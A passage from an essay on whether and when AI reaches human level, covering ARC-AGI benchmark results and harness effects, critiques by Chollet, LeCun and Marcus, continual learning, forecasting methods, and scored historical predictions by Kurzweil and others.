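| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
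| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% on the second set as noise, so the 3.0% was effectively zero. The 0.50% comes from a revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score at launch was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

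GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same hidden games but use different harnesses, the software that shows the model each frame and passes back its move. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses a long game so the model can reuse its earlier work.

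OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters so much. The official harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell about forty frames would reach that limit. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

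The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with an adapter, with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness. However, the adapter gives the model no hints about the games, and it lets the model remember its reasoning from the previous move, as people do. The 99.9% is therefore arguably the fairer figure for comparing Astra with humans, while comparisons between companies are arguably fairer using its 62.7% from the standard harness.

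Humans can solve 100% of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, calls this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

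### What Chollet makes of the gains

A high score can't refute Chollet's definition, but he also predicted which methods would work. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", and The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. The results on the first set largely support him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached only 5% four years later. Scores rose sharply with o3, which used far more computation on each puzzle. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling this a "surprising and important step-function increase".

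That success supports his criticism of pretraining alone, but it also shows how quickly developers could make up for the weakness. They kept using language models and trained them to reason for longer before answering.

It is harder to say whether the later systems satisfy his definition, because the tests only partly measure intelligence as he defines it. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The model then starts the test with much more prior knowledge, and the hidden puzzles are less new to it. Its score goes up, though the formula may give no credit for the gain. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two sets, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC files use, although the prompt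 mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

*PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether a system that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. Cost is another problem. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Astra's run in the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 for each game they attempted.

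The games were meant to be harder to prepare for, because the hidden ones use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. In one test, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's score is therefore better evidence of learning than the earlier results. But the score counts only actions within a game, which are part of the experience term. It leaves out how much related material was in the model's training data, so it can't show whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense.

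Before these gains, Chollet had said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, his foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the foundation wants its next tests to cover open-ended innovation. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Once Astra understood the rules, it usually needed fewer actions than people did.

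The foundation said in advance that a top score on the third test would not prove that AGI had arrived, so it would be a little unfair for critics to say that a fourth test changes the standard after machines have met it. But a series that adds a harder test whenever machines pass the last one can't show that machines are far from human level. The first test lasted about five years before a system did well on it, the second at most sixteen months, and the third about six months.

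### LeCun and models of the world

LeCun thinks that a system trained to predict text doesn't acquire a proper model of the world. People can predict the results of their actions because they have watched and handled things, and he believes that writing leaves out most of this knowledge. Dreyfus earlier made a similar criticism of lists of facts.

In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He thought that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023 language models were answering such questions correctly, presumably by piecing the answer together from many sentences about tables, trays and moving things. LeCun may still be right that text leaves out a lot, but he underestimated how much a network could infer from it.

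In 2023 he also offered a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and errors are independent, then an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 20,000 tokens has a chance of about two in a billion. Yet reasoning models routinely write out reasoning of that length, and they do better than when they answer immediately. The formula is correct if mistakes are never fixed, but these models can notice a mistake and go back. LeCun had said that fixing the problem would require a major redesign. Training with reinforcement learning might count as one, but the models still predict one token at a time, which he blamed for the problem.

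Yann LeCun wants systems that predict how an abstract summary of a scene will change, rather than predicting every word or pixel. In 2025 his team at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple grasping and placing movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that the approach works for movement, but no system built this way has matched language models across intellectual tasks.

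Astra's play is evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's claim. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes, in its own compact notation, on where objects were, which controls moved them and what it had to do next. One note recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. Those notes work as a model of a small world. A defender of LeCun could answer that a sixteen-colour grid that waits for the player to move is nothing like a physical environment such as a kitchen.

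### Marcus and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks lack reliable symbolic reasoning, the ability to apply a rule to any item. In the 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, they typically answered 1110, because they had learned that the last digit was always 0 instead of learning to copy it. Modern language models can easily copy most unfamiliar strings, but Marcus argues that the same underlying weakness still causes errors on harder problems.

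In June 2025 Marcus cited results from researchers at Apple who had tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, but the models' accuracy collapsed as the number grew, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Critics replied that most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and that the models could write a program that solves the puzzle. Both replies are fair, but Marcus could still say that he expects a computer to avoid the careless mistakes people make.

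He has long recommended hybrids that combine networks with symbolic programs, and such hybrids work. AlphaProof, for example, pairs a language model with a conventional proof checker. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. It reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% on the same kind of puzzle suggests that a large language model can get much further without a hand-designed symbolic solver.

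Astra makes the dispute harder to judge. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners for each game. Marcus can call that a hybrid, but the network wrote the symbolic part, so its designers didn't have to build the solvers.

In late 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, which looks much closer since Astra, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The objection is right if the bar is a typical person, since hardly anyone makes Nobel-calibre discoveries. Forrester also reports Marcus's fair complaint that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen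 Huang, offered "no evidence and no definitions" when he declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

### Continual learning and data efficiency

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models' lack of *continual learning* is a major obstacle to replacing workers. A new employee gets better at the job over months, but a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after its release, so whatever it learns from a user has to fit in its notes or in the text of the conversation. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending the student away after a mistake, and giving the next one written instructions, which would teach nobody to play.

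Developers could keep training each copy while it is in use, but new training tends to damage older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training each copy separately would also be expensive, because customers could no longer share one set of model weights.

Better notes can partly substitute for changing a model's internal numbers. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing only what the model could remember, and Astra learned unfamiliar games without any such change. But those games take people at most about twenty minutes. Notes might work less well for skills built up over a year, much of which people can't put into words.

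Current systems also need far more examples than people do. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself, played 196 million games. A person playing without a break, at two hours a game, would need nearly 45,000 years to play that many. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 200 years and at first still couldn't cope with unfamiliar maps, which give human beginners no trouble. Sublime concludes that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while the language model Llama-3.1-405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much.

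The comparison is less lopsided if one counts everything children take in. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 10^14 bytes,

about as much data as the training text of the largest language models. He uses the figure to argue that machines should learn from video. It also weakens the claim that children learn from very little, though much of what they see is repetitive and blind children learn to talk and reason too. Evolution gives children a head start as well, which Chollet's formula would count among their priors.

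A company can train a model once and copy it, so data inefficiency matters less to a company than to a learner. It matters most where examples are scarce or nobody can check the answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field only if the underlying model knows the field well and the field provides an exact test of success. If so, they could not automate much ordinary work, such as managing people, unless their skills carry over from other fields.

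### How long a missing part might take to find

If the critics are right that current methods will never reach human level, the wait depends on how soon someone finds a better method. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander says that LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, and that Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Alexander asks when to expect another advance as large as the transformer of 2017 or modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

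His answer relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. One way to derive it is to assume that the present is a random moment in the interval between two advances. The probability of waiting more than another *t* years is then

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years. The probability of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an advance sooner. For an advance as large as deep learning, *T* is sixteen years, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who rejects language models should give the necessary shift a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

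The figure depends much more on the assumed rate of advances than on Lindy's law. Without Lindy's law, if such advances came at random once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%. But Alexander's list has only four advances at least as large as the transformer in about seventy years, counting the first neural networks of the 1950s and the multi-layer networks of 1967. That is one every seventeen or eighteen years, which gives only a 16% chance within three years. The list also has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010.

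A bigger problem is that the next large advance may not supply what is missing. If human-level intelligence requires both a way to keep learning and a better model of the world, and these are separate discoveries, it could take much longer to achieve. Alexander's 25% is the chance of an advance of a certain size, which is the same as the chance of human-level AI only if one such advance is enough and developers can use it quickly.

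He addresses the delay between discovery and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. This is plausible for a method that suits existing chips, but less so for one that uses sparse, brain-like connections, which those chips handle badly. He also answers the objection that each discovery is harder than the last by saying that the number of researchers has grown enough to compensate.

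Finally, he argues that companies have little reason to look for a new method while the current one keeps improving. If progress stalled, they would try the proposals they already had, and he expects one of them would work within months. Reasoning models are a good example, since they arrived at about the time larger pretraining runs were starting to disappoint. But one success doesn't show that a suitable proposal will always be available, and the field went without one for a long time in the decades before 2010.

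### A sudden successor to language models

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with the critics that language models will not reach human level, but he finds this alarming. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out. In his view, that method let people who evolved as hunter-gatherers invent writing, science and computers without anyone redesigning their brains, and a program that used it could do the same.

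He doubts that training a model to imitate people can produce such a learner. A person's ideas change as they learn, so an imitator with fixed internal numbers would have to reproduce, within its calculations, the whole process of learning from months or years of experience. Reinforcement learning after pretraining goes beyond imitation, so his argument doesn't rule out a language model that learns continually. He expects that route to fail too, but that expectation is more a judgment than a proof.

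Byrnes also expects the change to be abrupt. He thinks hardly anyone will pay attention to the new method while it is weaker than existing language models, and that little further work may then be needed to reach a system far beyond human ability. Such a system could also run on very little hardware, since he puts the brain's computing power at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. At that rate, thirty years of human experience would take about 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A single H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, could do that much computation in about three years if it could store the necessary information and move it fast enough.

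The history of AI gives some reason to doubt such a sudden jump. Neural networks, speech recognition and language models all improved over years, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable recent ideas showed their full benefit only in very large training runs. Byrnes can reply that those were different methods, and that the brain shows that a better method can work with little power and little text. His view is hard to test in advance, because rising scores for language models are not evidence about a method nobody has found.

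## How well predictions of both kinds have held up

Byrnes's prediction may go untested for years, but many older ones can already be checked. By 2018, the research project AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Few people have tried to score such predictions. The most systematic attempt is by Armstrong and colleagues, who examined five famous ones in 2014.

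### Turning an argument into a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count a statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false. They sort predictions into four types. A *timeline* is a predicted date for a milestone, such as the one Turing gave. A *scenario* is a claim about what will follow under certain conditions, for example that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. A *plan* is a claim that a particular project would work, such as scanning a brain and running the scan on a computer. *Issues and metastatements* are claims about obstacles or about the whole field, including the claim that AI is impossible.

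They also classify prediction methods. A causal model explains what produces the outcome, while a non-causal model only extends a trend, such as Moore's law. The "outside view" treats a case as one of a group of similar ones. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictors mix these methods. For example, people who forecast from computing power often extend a trend for the hardware but rely on judgement for the sufficiency premise.

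Armstrong and colleagues separate *grind*, work that steady effort and money will complete, from *insight*, which requires a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come, such as the one needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast based on computing power therefore needs separate evidence that only grind remains. They thought brain emulation was one of the few areas where forecasters had supplied that evidence. Their judgment seems generous, since nobody can yet reliably emulate even a roundworm's brain.

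Philosophical arguments seldom include anything an engineer could observe, so Armstrong and colleagues look for the most reasonable testable claim behind each one. From Lucas's argument they extract the prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Sometimes they find very little to test. Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical theorem that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This still allows a program that beats people in every situation they will ever meet, so it doesn't rule out AI, although it seems to. An author can also disown the extracted prediction, as Lucas fairly could if self-reference gave engineers no trouble.

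### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Searle

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues think this prediction was about as credible as one could be at the time, because the organisers knew computers well and had divided the problem sensibly. It was still very wrong. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that familiar words such as "abstraction" made the tasks seem simpler than they were.

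That verdict is a little harsh, because the organisers promised an advance rather than a solution, and Newell and Simon came to the meeting with a program that proved theorems in logic. A reader's comment on *AI prediction case study 1*, an earlier version of the analysis, compares the proposal to a project estimate, with a staff, a scope and a deadline. People often fit such estimates to the available budget instead of working out how long the job will take.

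Dreyfus had no expertise in computing, yet Armstrong and colleagues find his 1965 paper remarkably accurate about ambiguity, context and how early success in AI led to disappointment. They think his main mistake was taking his claims to extremes. A reader in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the Dartmouth group over him, but doing so would have been a mistake. However, Armstrong and colleagues were writing in 2014, before language models contradicted some of his forecasts.

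They extract three predictions from the intuitions behind Searle's Chinese Room:

- Philosophical progress on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design AI.
- Programs built from hand-labelled symbols will fail, because their designers wrongly credit them with understanding.
- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions in software.

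Armstrong and colleagues counted the predictions about philosophical progress and hand-labelled symbols as correct, because researchers moved away from symbolic programs. It is doubtful that philosophy deserves the credit, since engineers changed methods mainly because neural networks worked better. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components. That prediction has done badly so far, as the most capable systems run on ordinary chips. But companies have spent nearly all their money on those chips, so the two kinds of hardware have not been compared on equal terms.

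### Kurzweil's record

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains dated predictions based largely on the falling price of computation. Armstrong and colleagues split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements. In a later exercise, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements about 2019, with the results reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

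| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 86%, while the volunteers' figure was 42%. He still claims 86%, according to a 2026 Russian news report, РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества*.

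Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. But nobody has measured how well a cautious person would have done in 1999, so there is nothing to compare it with. The prediction for 2019 with the best average score was that a human underclass would still exist. The five that every volunteer marked false were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. The score depends on how the scorer divides the text. A prediction with two true parts and one false part can count as a single failure or as two successes and a failure.

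Kurzweil's hardware forecast matters most for the argument from computing power. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 to perform 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for the brain. The critical blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 that performed 1.1 × 10^13, about 1,800 times fewer. Graphics cards performed more calculations per dollar, but not enough to close the gap. AI advanced anyway because companies bought thousands of chips instead of waiting for one cheap computer to match a brain.

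Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He still expects human-level AI around then, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. GPT-4.5 has already passed a version of the test with five-minute chats. But in 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029 under much stricter rules, with two-hour interviews, and that bet is still open. Kurzweil recalls that experts at a Stanford conference about his forecast thought human-level AI would take a hundred years. If it arrives before about 2064, the midpoint between the two forecasts, his will have been closer.

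### Models and judgement

Armstrong and colleagues trust models more than expert judgement, partly because research has found that experts do best on repeated tasks that they can break into parts and that give them quick feedback. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI gets almost no feedback. In other fields, simple formulas built from experts' own criteria often predict better than the experts do. Kurzweil seems to fit this pattern, because he did reasonably well by extending trends in computing but was a poor judge of his own results.

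One way to test a trend is to ask whether it would still have held if history had gone differently. Moore's law passes this test, because so many companies and technologies contributed to it that removing any one would probably have changed little. Kurzweil's broader "Law of Accelerating Returns" fails because it puts the evolution of life and the growth of technology on a single curve, and a badly timed meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years.

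The five case studies are weak evidence for preferring models. Dreyfus did well without one, and fewer than half of the judgements of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were "true" or "weakly true". A better reason to prefer models is that people can find the faulty part of one. When Cotra's date began to look too late, critics could trace much of the error to the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed.

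### The collection of dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The dates clustered 16 to 25 years after the predictions were made, a range that included 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A cynical explanation is that predictors choose a date close enough to make their work seem relevant but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can check it.

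Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and the 2014 paper repeated this, but the conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing how each person reached a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures.

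| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The clustering remains, but mainly among people who work on general AI or write about the future. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection that leaves out duplicates and survey results and contains 65 predictions. For those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among researchers working on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 members. The gap may be a selection effect, because people who expect success soon are more likely to choose the field. People who made public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people in surveys.

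The same bias affects the field's reputation for early optimism. All six pre-1980 predictions in the collection put human-level AI less than thirty years away. But a survey from the early 1970s covered about ten times as many people, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts also notes that when predicted dates are spread over a century, most must be wrong, though the distribution as a whole could still be informative.

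### Whether human level has been reached

All these scores assume that human-level AI had not arrived when the predictions were scored. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it now has, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They judge machines by what they can do, as people judge one another. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest requires only basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the expert level requires olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the best language models meet the two lower levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the highest, which few humans reach.

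*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. Other critics say that human minds and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. This objection matters to whether the models think as people do, but much less to what they can do, because knowing that a system predicts tokens doesn't reveal which jobs it will do well.

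People who deny that AGI has arrived usually apply a different standard. The ARC Prize Foundation judges by efficient learning, so it did not call GPT-6 Astra AGI. Marcus emphasises reliability and reasoning. Both could accept every test result that Chen and colleagues cite and still reject their conclusion.

Machines still have a mixed record on the intellectual tasks a typical person does. Current systems write, translate, program and do mathematics better than most people. But without continual learning, they find it much harder to get steadily better at an unfamiliar office job over a year, as a typical person does. Whether machines have reached human level therefore depends partly on whether such a job counts as one long task or many short ones.

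### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts use different milestones too, which accounts for part of the spread in their dates.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and other set tests | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, April 2026 | AI that can take over an AI company's programming | 2028 |
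| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes a two-hour Turing test and assembles a model car, among other tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, June 2026 | AI that outperforms top experts in most non-physical work | 2050 |

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two dates four years apart because its questions use different standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is much higher. A Korean blog post, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), summarises it as beating the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The date from the institute's panel also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

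Lee compares these forecasts with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Benaich otherwise scores his predictions strictly, and marked only two of his previous ten fully correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But "AGI 2027" is already true by Chen and colleagues' standard and could easily be false by the Forecasting Research Institute's.

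Kokotajlo and his colleagues reason largely from computation, combining growth in computing power and algorithms with trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Kurzweil also reasons from computation. The institute's panel and Metaculus pool people who reason in both ways, so their medians do not test either kind of argument. Those who start from what systems lack, such as Deutsch and LeCun, seldom commit to a year. Brooks is an exception. In 2018 he published predictions with dates up to 2050, and he began scoring them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

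### The limits of any score

Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed is wrong, and every later one is still open. The 15 expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection therefore had to be wrong, however sensible their reasoning was. Once human-level AI arrives, many cautious forecasts will turn out to have been too late. The predictions also all concern the same event, so 95 of them are far from 95 independent tests of a method.

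People also tend to remember the most dramatic failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five settled so far came true. The website Boys Who Cried AI collects failed predictions, including Moravec's 2010 date. A collection of sceptics' mistakes would be just as easy to compile, and could include Dreyfus on chess and LeCun on what machines can learn from text.

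Claims that machines will never reach human level, such as Landgrebe and Smith's, are even harder to score. Building a human-level machine would refute them, but no number of failed attempts could confirm them, because someone might still succeed later. For the same reason, even a thousand years of failure would not refute claims that human-level AI is possible, such as Chalmers's, though success would confirm them.
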